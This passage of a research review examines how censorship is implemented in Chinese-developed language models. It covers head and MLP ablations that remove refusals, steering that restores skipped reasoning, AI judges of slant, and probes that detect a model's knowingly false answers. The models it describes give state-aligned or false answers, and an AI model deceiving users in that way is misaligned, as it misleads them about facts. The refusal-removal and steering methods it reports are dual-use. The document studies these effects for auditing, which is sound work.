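| Qwen2.5 | 7B and 72B | 89% and 99% | 0.906 and 0.016 |

*Depth is the head's layer as a share of the model's layers. Effects are in nats per token, from Frank.*

Changing one head had less effect in the larger model of every pair. If this holds generally, searching for a single decisive head will work less well on the large models most people use.

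A head that ranks first in the swap test also isn't necessarily a gate in Frank's sense. In Qwen2.5-72B, the top head is in the final layer, so it has no later heads to trigger.

The location can depend on the search method too. In Llama-3.3-70B, one screen picked a head in layer 77 and another picked a head in layer 26. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120.

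### Do these heads change the written answers?

These are all measurements of probabilities or internal signals. Frank also checked whether changing heads in Phi-4-mini stopped it from refusing. Human raters labelled 33 answers in each condition without knowing which heads he had changed.

| Heads changed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
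| Seven heads in one later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads across layers | 14 |

*From Frank.*

Changing the gate alone made almost no difference to the answers. The drops from 33 to 30 could be chance, but the drop to eight is far too large to be. Of the 15 prompts that had a rated answer both with and without the ten-head change, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

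Changing ten heads worked better than changing 26, so the choice of heads mattered more than the number. No condition changed ten random heads spread over the same layers, a control that would have shown how much of the effect came from disrupting several layers at once. The raters recorded only whether each answer was a refusal, so an incoherent reply could count as a success.

The same approach failed in Gemma. When Frank changed all the selected groups of heads together, the model still refused 29 of 30 prompts, down from 30. Later heads in Gemma depend on the gate, but that dependence has little effect on whether the model refuses.

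Internal measurements also predicted individual answers poorly in Phi. Across 96 answers, refusal had a correlation of 0.43 with the change in the model's internal signal, but this came from differences between conditions. Within a condition, the correlation was −0.09, although most conditions had too few differing answers to measure it well.

Frank didn't repeat the human-rated test on political questions in Qwen3-8B, so the evidence for that model's gate consists of small internal effects. The best evidence about written answers comes from a different model refusing a different kind of request.

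### MLP blocks in Qwen3.5-9B

In a study of Qwen3.5-9B, s314 attributes most of the censorship signal to MLP blocks. This is one person's self-published work on a single model, so the figures are more tentative than results that several groups have reproduced.

According to s314, the MLP blocks in layers 11 to 20 write 69% to 93% of the signal. Layers 20 to 31 then read and repeat it. The study describes these later layers as so redundant that setting 600 of their neurons to zero changed nothing. A neuron is an intermediate value that an MLP block calculates before producing its output.

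That result is weaker than it sounds. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 32 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, so the 600 neurons are only about 0.4% of the 147,456 in layers 20 to 31. The signal may well be redundant, but the 600 neurons could also have been too few or the wrong ones. Removing whole MLP blocks, or removing more neurons until the answers change, would test this better.

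A component's share of the written signal has the same limitation as direct attribution. It credits the component that writes the signal, even if an earlier attention layer supplied the cue. Suppose an attention layer signals that a question is about Tiananmen, and an MLP block turns that cue into a large push towards a state-aligned answer. The MLP block would get nearly all the credit, although it would have written nothing without the cue.

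The study also finds that the censorship directions in the base model and the post-trained model differ most in the writing layers. This supports Frank's view that post-training adds a policy about when to express existing knowledge. It doesn't prove that the policy is stored in those layers, because changes in earlier layers would alter the input to the MLP blocks. Researchers could test this by copying the post-trained weights of layers 11 to 20 into the base model and checking whether its answers become more slanted.

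### Heads against MLP blocks

The two accounts do not contradict each other, because they describe different models that behave differently. In an exploratory set of 24 questions, Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused 33%, while Qwen3.5-9B refused none and slanted its answers instead. He also found that the strongest head's direct contribution to refusal was much weaker in Qwen3.5. A method that scores words such as "Sorry" is bound to detect less suppression in a model that answers with propaganda.

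The models are also built differently. In Qwen3.5-9B, only one layer in four uses ordinary attention, and these layers have 128 query heads in total, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of accessing each earlier token directly.

In Frank's data, MLP blocks play a large role in Qwen3-8B. They supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on the varied set of 120 pairs, but about 61% on prompts concentrated on a single topic, which is close to the lower end of s314's range. When Frank swapped whole MLP blocks and scored the effect along the political direction, the top blocks had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. This kind of difference is expected, because an MLP block does a whole layer's work and the gate is one of 32 heads in its layer. Still, Frank's focus on heads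 isn't evidence that MLP blocks are unimportant.

Research on harmful requests suggests how heads and MLP blocks might work together. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes on each component's output to see where information about harm was easiest to read. They also measured how much each component's output raised the probability of refusal words, and whether that effect was larger for harmful prompts than harmless ones.

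Information about harm was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in early layers. MLP blocks contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 post-trained models. Post-training strengthened this contribution in every pair of base and post-trained models, but didn't consistently make harm easier to detect.

Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two steps were connected. Altering early attention outputs changed the model's tendency to refuse. Also resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change, while resetting later attention outputs removed substantially less. So the early attention outputs affected refusal largely through the later MLP blocks.

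The same division of labour could reconcile Frank's results with s314's, but the locations don't match neatly. In the post-trained models that Weng and colleagues studied, a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' writing towards refusal came from the last quarter of the layers, whereas the writing layers in Qwen3.5-9B are in the middle. This may be because s314 follows a censorship signal, while Weng and colleagues measure support for refusal words, which could appear in later layers.

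The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of attention and MLP blocks. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) found that attention contributed more than MLP blocks to the refusal direction in four open-weight models.

Applying the reset test to political questions in Qwen3.5-9B would be a good way to settle this. If changing attention before layer 11 made the answers less slanted, and resetting the MLP blocks in layers 11 to 20 restored the slant, then attention would be supplying the cue that the MLP blocks act on. If changing attention had no effect, s314's account would not need an attention trigger.

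### What "localised" can mean

Frank's dose experiment eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen by changing the hidden state at a single layer near the middle of the model. This is the strongest evidence that censorship in the model has been localised, though to a layer rather than a specific attention head.

Changing the hidden state at that layer can prevent a refusal even if the layer doesn't contain the policy and the weights responsible are spread over many layers before and after it. Everything the earlier layers have computed about a question must pass through that state, and roughly twenty later layers use it to produce an answer.

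"Localised" can reasonably mean that a researcher can change the decision at a narrow place in the model. It doesn't mean that one part of the model contains the decision, or that deleting that part would remove the censorship. In Phi-4-mini, the gate affects several later heads, yet the model refused almost as often without the gate's normal contribution. An auditor who finds a promising head still has to change it, read the model's answers, and compare them with the answers after an equally large change to other heads.

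## Does the mechanism change with the language of the question or with visible reasoning?

Frank computed his political direction from questions in English, but China's rules cover services whose users mostly write in Chinese. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model suppresses a topic only in one language, or mainly when it skips its reasoning, an auditor who tests it under other conditions may find little suppression to explain.

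### The same topics in English and Chinese

GLM-Z1-9B, Zhipu's reasoning model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused three of the 16 questions in Chinese (18.8%), on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The refusals were probably not due to ignorance, since the model had supplied the facts in English.

The Chinese set lacks the milder questions that the English one includes. This matters little for GLM-Z1, which also answered the harsher English questions, but it could explain why Qwen3-8B's refusal rate is 25% in Chinese and 12.5% in English. The model refused four questions in each language. If all four English refusals were on the harsher questions, it refused 25% of comparable questions in both languages.

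Three refusals could also be chance. If they fell at random among 16 English and 16 Chinese questions, all three would be on Chinese questions about 11% of the time. But GLM-Z1, GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 together refused none of 128 English questions and 11 of 64 Chinese ones, which is hard to attribute to chance. Refusals increased from English to Chinese by the same amount in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as in GLM-Z1, so extra refusals in Chinese aren't by themselves a sign of Chinese state censorship.

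The models differ much more in what they write when they don't refuse, as the full ratings from Frank's human review show.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

*Human ratings of 32 Chinese-language answers per model, from Frank. An answer can fall into several categories.*

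There seem to be 32 answers per model because each model answered the 16 questions twice, once normally and once while Frank ablated a control direction unrelated to politics. Only half of the 128 answers therefore came from unmodified models. The raters found propaganda in 29 of 64 answers in each half, which suggests that the control ablation did not affect how often propaganda appeared.

The two raters agreed well on propaganda (kappa 0.79), fairly well on accuracy (0.68) and moderately on wrong facts (0.54). Their disagreements were too small to explain the difference between GLM-4, with 28 accurate answers, and Qwen2.5, with one. Asking in Chinese therefore doesn't necessarily make a model from a Chinese company answer with propaganda. Even two models from the same company can differ. Frank's automated judge, which scored support for the government's narrative from 1 to 5, gave GLM-4's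 Chinese answers 1.08 and GLM-Z1's 3.75.

### A language effect that other models share

Pan and Xu found that every model they tested, including the American ones, refused more often in Chinese than in English. The difference in refusal rates between languages was smaller than the difference between models from Chinese and non-Chinese developers.

State-aligned answers follow a similar pattern. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that accept images and text, seven of them from China. They collected 21,708 answers about politically sensitive images and people, half in each language. Two AI judges labelled every answer. In a sample of 200 answers, the labels matched the majority view of three human experts 89.2% of the time.

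Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a state-aligned answer. It raised them in every model, including non-Chinese ones such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's Pixtral. The Chinese models gave such answers more often overall, but the language effect was about the same size whatever the model's origin.

If switching from English to Chinese triples the odds of a state-aligned answer, the gap in percentage points depends on the English rate. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A model that gives state-aligned answers 5% of the time in English has odds of 5 to 95. Tripling them gives 15 to 95, or about 14%, a gap of 9 points. If the English rate is 30%, the same tripling gives about 56%, a gap of 26 points. The language has the same effect on the odds in both cases, so a wide gap is weak evidence that a developer trained in a special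 rule for Chinese.

Waight and colleagues' work on state-coordinated media suggests that training text could account for much of the shared effect. A model might have learned about Xinjiang largely from such media in Chinese and from foreign newspapers in English.

In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated a newer reasoning model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Among the languages tested, the slant is therefore specific to Chinese rather than general to languages other than English. Either a trained rule or slanted Chinese training text would produce this pattern.

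### Does the language change the route inside the model?

Frank argues that Chinese input switches a model to a different response policy without changing how it detects a sensitive topic. The model's answers fit this account, but his English-based probes and directions don't show what happens to the same signals when a question is in Chinese.

The model may use the same direction for suppression in English and Chinese, with Chinese wording pushing the hidden state further along it. If so, intervening on a direction found in English should also reduce suppression in Chinese, though it might need a stronger intervention. If a separate process handles Chinese questions, the same intervention might have no effect on them. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the effect on the same questions in both languages.

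Each language also needs its own matched controls. Subtracting the average for English controls from the average for sensitive Chinese questions would give a direction that mostly represents the Chinese language. Steering along it might change the answers simply by making the model treat the question as English.

Researchers can apply a model's final conversion into token probabilities at a middle layer to see which tokens are most probable there. In s314's study of Qwen3.5-9B, the middle layers held Chinese tokens even when the question was in English. This does not establish that an internal switch to Chinese causes the censorship, because s314 measured no effect of these tokens on the answer. A model trained on a lot of Chinese might represent cooking or geometry with Chinese tokens too, so English questions on such subjects would be an obvious control.

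### Skipping the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 and similar models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before giving the final answer. Cyberey and Evans studied three smaller versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. On sensitive questions, these models often wrote the closing marker straight after the opening one and answered without reasoning. Cyberey and Evans call this thought suppression.

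They used 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese government, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions.

| Model size | Prompts | Skipped reasoning | Refused | Share of refusals with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Sensitive | 59.8% | 25.0% | 99% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 2.0% | 6.6% | 15% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 75.3% | 32.4% | 97% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 5.1% | 23.0% | 19% |
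| 32 billion | Sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% | 95% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% | 10% |

*From Cyberey and Evans. The last column is calculated from their percentages. The models skipped their reasoning on 1.6% to 3.0% of harmless prompts.*

The last column shows that these models usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request but almost never before refusing a political one. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ in their visible reasoning, even if they share some internal mechanism.

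The models also often skipped reasoning without refusing. On 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, the response contained neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase. Many of these answers repeated the government's position. The models mostly refused questions about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests, but mostly answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and Tibetan independence. This may be because the government wants people to repeat its position on Taiwan but prefers silence about Tiananmen.

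The exact rates are hard to generalise because one of the two prompt collections contains questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the harmless prompts are everyday instructions instead of matched political questions. The trigger may also be broader than Chinese politics. When Cyberey and Evans asked the largest model how propaganda could turn public opinion against someone, without mentioning China, it skipped its reasoning and began, "In China, we firmly believe that the truth is the most powerful weapon."

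### Turning the first token into a direction

Thought suppression is unusually easy to measure. After the opening marker, these models write a single line break if they are about to reason and a double line break if they are about to stop. Each is one token, so a prompt's score is the difference between two probabilities:

s(x) = p(double line break | x) − p(single line break | x)

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to reason. Cyberey and Evans's refusal score is much noisier, because it depends on sampling five 15-token openings and searching them for typical phrases.

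They then calculated a weighted mean difference, as they had for refusal, but with s(x) as the weight. They used about 1,800 prompts to compute candidate vectors, 1,000 to choose the best one and another 2,200 to test it.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's position along the vector tracked its score closely, and better than positions along the refusal vectors in other models tracked refusal. Moving the hidden states to the neutral point made the two line breaks about equally likely. Pushing the hidden states further from suppression made the model more likely to reason.

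This shows that the vector controls whether the model reasons, but not that skipping the reasoning causes the censored answer. DeepSeek may have trained the model on political answers without reasoning, so that it learned to produce the empty reasoning and the official tone together. Most of the high-scoring prompts were political, so the vector may also represent political sensitivity, and steering along it could change the answer directly.

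A cleaner test would start the model's reply with the opening marker and a single line break, without changing the hidden states. DeepSeek recommends this to make sure that the model reasons. If the answers became more accurate, the missing reasoning would be part of the reason they had been inaccurate. Consistent with this explanation, the models refused at most 8% of the sensitive prompts on which they did reason, although those prompts may have been the milder ones.

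### What the restored reasoning contained

Cyberey and Evans gave a few examples of steering's effects. In one, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. With steering, it reasoned at length and described a violent crackdown on pro-democracy protesters, with tanks and deaths, so it did have relevant knowledge. But it also wrote that the protests began that day, although they began in April, and it mentioned tear gas and rubber bullets but not soldiers firing live ammunition.

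In the second example, the user asked for talking points in favour of Taiwan's independence, and the unmodified model replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Mild steering produced a muddled list that proposed making Taiwan a "special province of China", and stronger steering produced a list that argued for independence. Cyberey and Evans describe the model as finally recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. This overinterprets the list, because the user had asked for arguments for independence. The model's reasoning also wrongly stated that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing.

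In the third example, steering restored the model's reasoning but not the answer. The user wanted code words based on Winnie the Pooh, a nickname for Xi Jinping, to get criticism past online censors. The steered model reasoned that the request might be harmful and still refused. Stronger steering removed the refusal, but the answer mostly recommended gentle humour and described Winnie the Pooh as a baker. An auditor who checked only whether the model had started to reason would have recorded both attempts as successes.

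### When the reasoning carries the restriction

A model can also mention a topic in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that refusals were rare, but that 11.1% of valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords even though the reasoning did. This mismatch was most common on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation. Some of these answers may have used different words for the topic, so the keyword test can identify suspicious answers but can't measure the rate of censorship.

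Qwen3.5-9B can state the restriction openly in its visible reasoning, as it did when s314 asked about Tiananmen and it cited Chinese law. Anyone can read this reason without access to the weights, whereas an auditor of the older DeepSeek models could only notice that the reasoning was empty. But the stated reason may not be the true one, because a model can learn to write a legal justification for an answer that other parts of the computation have already determined.

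But the written reasoning also affects the answer, because the model generates each word from all the words before it. Steering the hidden state at the end of the question doesn't remove a sentence about Chinese law that the model writes later, so that sentence can still influence the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern for refusal in general. It found that refusal in reasoning models depends on the written reasoning as well as on the hidden states, so a direction read from the prompt alone is incomplete.

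An auditor should therefore retest a direction whenever the language or the reasoning mode changes. If a model's reasoning can be turned off, testing in English and Chinese with reasoning on and off gives four combinations. The auditor can ask the same sensitive questions and matched controls in all four, compute a direction in one, and apply it unchanged in the other three, while someone fluent in the language checks the facts. The auditor should read the unmodified answers first. GLM-Z1 refused none of Frank's English questions, so an auditor working only in English would have had no refusals to compute a refusal direction from.

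## Can the tools detect false or slanted answers as well as refusals?

Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers. If the model answers a question about detention in Xinjiang by describing vocational training, they put that prompt in the same group as the questions it answered honestly. The direction therefore carries little information about whether an answer is true.

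Comparing refused prompts with answered ones can even produce a direction that increases slant when it is used to reduce refusal. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, one that rises when the model refuses and one that rises when it slants an answer. Refused prompts average (6, 0). Half of the answered prompts get frank answers, at (0, 0), and half get slanted ones, at (0, 6), so the answered group averages (0, 3). Subtracting the answered average from the refused average gives (6, −3). Steering against this direction lowers the first number, which reduces refusal, but raises the second, which increases slant.

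Casademunt and colleagues found a case where fewer refusals came with more false answers. They tested two Qwen3 models that other developers had modified by removing a refusal direction derived from harmful requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one known fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. In Qwen3-32B, both rates fell. The developers had also lightly fine-tuned both models, so removing the direction may not explain the whole change.

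### Did Qwen models replace refusals with slant?

Frank argues that Alibaba's newer models slant their answers where older ones refused. The evidence comes from the 16 Chinese-language prompts. Frank's automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% (1 of 16) | 4.33 |
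| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% (4 of 16) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

*From Frank. The slant score leaves out refusals.*

Refusals rose from one in the first generation to four in the second, then fell to zero in the third. Frank summarises this as a fall from 25% to 0% over three generations, but the 25% is the second generation's rate. The fall is probably not due to chance. If four refusals were distributed at random among the 48 answers from Qwen3-8B and the two Qwen3.5 models, all four would come from Qwen3-8B only about 1% of the time. But the zero for Qwen3.5-9B depends on how a refusal is defined, because two of its answers were short scripted replies that the judge also tagged as refusals.

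The rise in slant is less convincing. Human raters had already found propaganda in nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers, so there was little room for an increase. Refusals can also change the average slant. If Qwen3-8B refused the four most sensitive prompts, its average covers only the twelve milder ones, whereas the Qwen3.5 averages cover nearly all the prompts. The average could then rise without any change in how a model answers a given question. The data are at least as consistent with a simpler explanation, in which all three generations slanted heavily in Chinese and Qwen3-8B also refused a few questions. The data also come from models of different sizes, all from one developer.

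### Can an AI judge recognise slant?

Nobody has checked the perfect 5.00 against human ratings, but Frank's data allow a rough check of the judge on four other models. Gemini's average scores were 4.33 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.54 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.83 for Phi-4-mini and 1.08 for GLM-4-9B. Ranking the models by how often human raters found propaganda gives the same order. The judge can evidently tell a heavily slanted model from a mostly factual one, but this check doesn't show that the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 is meaningful.

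In a related task, AI judges often disagreed with a human about finer distinctions. Frank had a human and several AI models sort the 96 answers from the three-model ablation experiment into eight categories. The human called 16% of the answers evasive, Claude Haiku 4.5 called 32% evasive, and Gemini 45%. Of the 43 answers Gemini called evasive, the human agreed on only 14. The human considered most of the others partly factual, and six of them accurate. When Frank merged the eight categories into three (confabulated, refused and everything else), the human and the AI judges agreed on nearly 90% of answers.

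Gemini therefore tended to treat incomplete answers as political. If it did the same when scoring slant, a model that gives vague answers would look more state-aligned than it is. The judges nearly always agreed on questions about Tiananmen but often disagreed on questions about Uyghurs, where more of the dispute concerns how to describe events.

Replacing the judge isn't always easy. Frank asked 20 models to classify answers about Chinese politics, and some refused. One company's models did the task in one generation, refused in the next, and went back to doing it in the one after that.

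### Substitution in models that read images

Yang and colleagues' study of image-reading models is a larger test of the same trend, with different prompts and judges. In it, 10.9% of the answers advanced the Chinese government's account and 4.1% were refusals. Three-quarters of the state-aligned answers used substitution, which replaces a sensitive subject with a harmless one. Substitution alone therefore appeared in about 8% of all answers, twice the refusal rate. For example, one model described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

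The balance between state-aligned answers and refusals depends heavily on the task. When the researchers asked a model to describe an image, 8.8% of answers were state-aligned and 0.9% were refusals. When they named the subject in text instead of showing an image, 36.5% were state-aligned and 25.0% were refusals. The text task is much closer to the questions used elsewhere in this literature, and refusals were still common there. The rates for images may be lower because a model that doesn't recognise the person or event in a picture has nothing to refuse or distort.

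Simple text searches miss most state-aligned answers. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. Even combined with other word and length checks, it missed 83.5% of them.

Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba models, with 2,412 answers from each.

| Model | State-aligned | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
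| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

*From Yang and colleagues.*

This is much stronger evidence of increasing slant than Frank's 16 prompts. The researchers report a p-value of 0.083 for the trend across generations, which is the lowest a two-sided rank test can give for four models, even when they are in perfect order. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those are perfectly rising or falling, which gives 2/24, or 0.083.

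"Replacement" is still a poor description, because state-aligned answers rose by 28 percentage points while refusals fell by about 4. Most of the new slant therefore can't have come from questions that older models refused. Longer answers may account for some of the increase, since the typical answer grew from about 200 characters to 800 and the judges flagged an answer if any part of it advanced the official account. Newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and so give slanted answers about more of them. The researchers acknowledge that differences in size and architecture could matter too.

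The AI judges in this study tended to miss state-aligned answers, the opposite error from Frank's judges. In the sample that human experts also labelled, Claude Opus 4.7 found only 44% of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned. When it did flag an answer, the experts agreed 86% of the time, so it would flag about 51 answers for every 100 the experts flagged. GPT-5.5 had a similar pattern.

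One set of judges reported two to three times as much evasion as a human did, and another reported about half as much state-aligned framing. The two studies used different models, instructions and answers, and the human experts often disagreed among themselves about framing, so an auditor can't apply a correction factor from one study to another. The size of a headline result can also depend on the judge. With Opus as the judge, state-aligned answers were 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in others, while with GPT-5.5 or the human experts the ratio was 1.6.

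### Ninety questions with checkable answers

Checking whether an answer contradicts a specific fact is easier than checking whether it is slanted. Casademunt and colleagues built their test around factual contradictions. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept 100 questions with the lowest scores, limiting how many came from each topic. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the final test.

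To build the list of facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts. One question is about when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled. Its listed facts include that he left in 1996 and settled in the United States. Two AI models agree on these facts, but no person verified the whole list.

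Questions that a model always refused were less likely to be selected than questions it answered falsely, because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored near zero. That suits a test of lie detection, but it means the rates can't show how often Qwen3 models give false answers on sensitive subjects in general.

Qwen3-32B gave 45% of the known facts in a typical answer. Across ten answers to each question, it stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 14% and 26%. Some of these facts are easy to infer from the question, but many are not.

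A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model knows something when the answer is harder to guess. If a question asks for a year and a country, and a model that knows neither guesses at random from ten plausible options for each, it has a 1% chance of getting both right. Over ten answers, the chance of at least one correct guess is about 10%. If the question asks for four such details instead of two, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

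A model that has learned the facts may still not represent its usual answer as false. If it was trained on both Chinese state media and foreign newspapers, it might have learned two incompatible accounts and simply produce one more often. Lie detection therefore requires a signal, in the hidden states or in the model's own judgement, that distinguishes the false account from the true one.

### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

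Casademunt and colleagues tested several ways to get that sign. An answer counted as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, included more than half of the known facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and included at most half of the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. The untruthful group can therefore include vague answers as well as false ones. The researchers left out answers that met neither definition.

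Each method's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers it flags and the share of truthful answers it passes, so a method that flags everything scores 50%. For example, when Qwen3-32B judged its own answers, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and passed 91.7% of the truthful ones, so its balanced accuracy was (80.9 + 91.7)/2 = 86.3%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | False alarms | Qwen3-VL-8B | False alarms |
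|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 91.8% | 6.1% | 96.3% | 6.5% |
| Model judges its answer as another model's | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2% | 29.0% |
| Model asked whether it was inaccurate | 75.3% | 27.0% | 34.4% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 43.0% | 82.7% | 3.2% |

*Balanced accuracy, and the share of truthful answers wrongly flagged, from Casademunt and colleagues.*

The best method that relied on the censored model was also the simplest. The researchers showed the model its own question and answer as if they came from another model, then asked whether the answer was accurate. With this method, Qwen3-32B came within six points of the uncensored judge. Qwen3-VL-8B was 13 points behind, but that comparison is shaky because the false-alarm rates are consistent with a total of only 31 truthful answers, in which case the probe's 3.2% would be a single false alarm.

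When asked directly whether its last response was inaccurate, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. It flagged 95.5% of the untruthful answers when they seemed to come from another model. The information needed to reject the answers was available in both cases, so a model's failure to flag its own false answer is poor evidence that it lacks the correct information.

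The probe used less compute than self-judgement because it needs only the hidden states, not a long written judgement. In Qwen3-VL-8B it was about as accurate overall, with fewer false alarms but more missed falsehoods. In Qwen3-32B it was 15 points less accurate.

The training data help explain why. Each of the 306 training pairs contains the same true statement twice, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one copy, the user has told the model to give accurate information, and in the other to give false information. Since the pairs include no false statements, the probe learns to tell apart the two instructions, or the state they put the model in, rather than truth and falsehood.

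Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent which of their statements are true. Its results on a public set of true and false answers make this interpretation doubtful. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the public set, the probe scored 0.61 in Qwen3-32B and 0.53 in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 0.8 on answers that a model had written while playing a deceptive role.

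The researchers calibrated the probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, but it flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers about sensitive Chinese subjects. Much of its score in that model may therefore reflect the subject rather than whether the answer is true.

### A larger set of training examples

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a far more varied set of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood. The probes are meant to detect what they call a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false. They say they don't try to detect an intention to deceive. In the training conversations, earlier text usually establishes the truth. For example, a model might report a result that contradicts what a tool has just returned.

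None of the four types of probe was trained specifically on answers about Chinese censorship. The simplest type averages linear probes from six layers. The most complex, called an axial probe, is a small neural network that reads all six layers and every token of the last exchange.

To use a probe, the researchers follow the model's answer with a question about whether it was truthful. They insert the reply "Yes" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "No" and subtract the second score from the first. If a sensitive topic raises both scores by 3, the subtraction cancels the increase. A "Yes" after a false answer is also false, so the difference should be larger for false answers than for true ones.

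They tested this on the answers that five Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave to Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80.

A probe with a high AUROC ranks answers well, but a threshold chosen in advance may not separate the truthful answers from the false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of honest conversations like those in the training data. In the four larger Qwen models, the axial probe then flagged at least 86% of the deceptive answers and at most 4% of the truthful ones. In the smallest, it flagged most truthful answers too. In Kimi K3, it flagged every deceptive answer and no truthful one. The averaged linear probe flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers in Kimi K3, even though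 it ranked answers extremely well.

These impressive figures come from an easy version of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the researchers used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. That excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The top of the scale is for answers that flatly deny well-documented events or insist that the government's view is the only valid one. Most slanted answers are subtler, and it is unknown how well these probes detect them.

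The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model. If two mild questions supplied all the truthful answers, a probe could rank them perfectly by recognising those questions. The researchers acknowledge that their error bars understate this uncertainty by treating answers to the same question as independent.

### Is a probe better than reading the answer?

This test can't show that a probe beats an uncensored reader, because an uncensored reader, Claude, supplied the labels. Claude saw only the question and the final answer, and a probe could at best match its labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider a different situation, in which an auditor has only Chinese models and those models won't flag state-aligned claims.

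Their baseline for that situation is self-report, which means asking the model whether it responded truthfully and comparing how likely it is to reply "No" or "Yes". Self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 in the Qwen3.5 models, below the best probes, and a perfect 1.00 in Kimi K3, so no probe could improve on it there.

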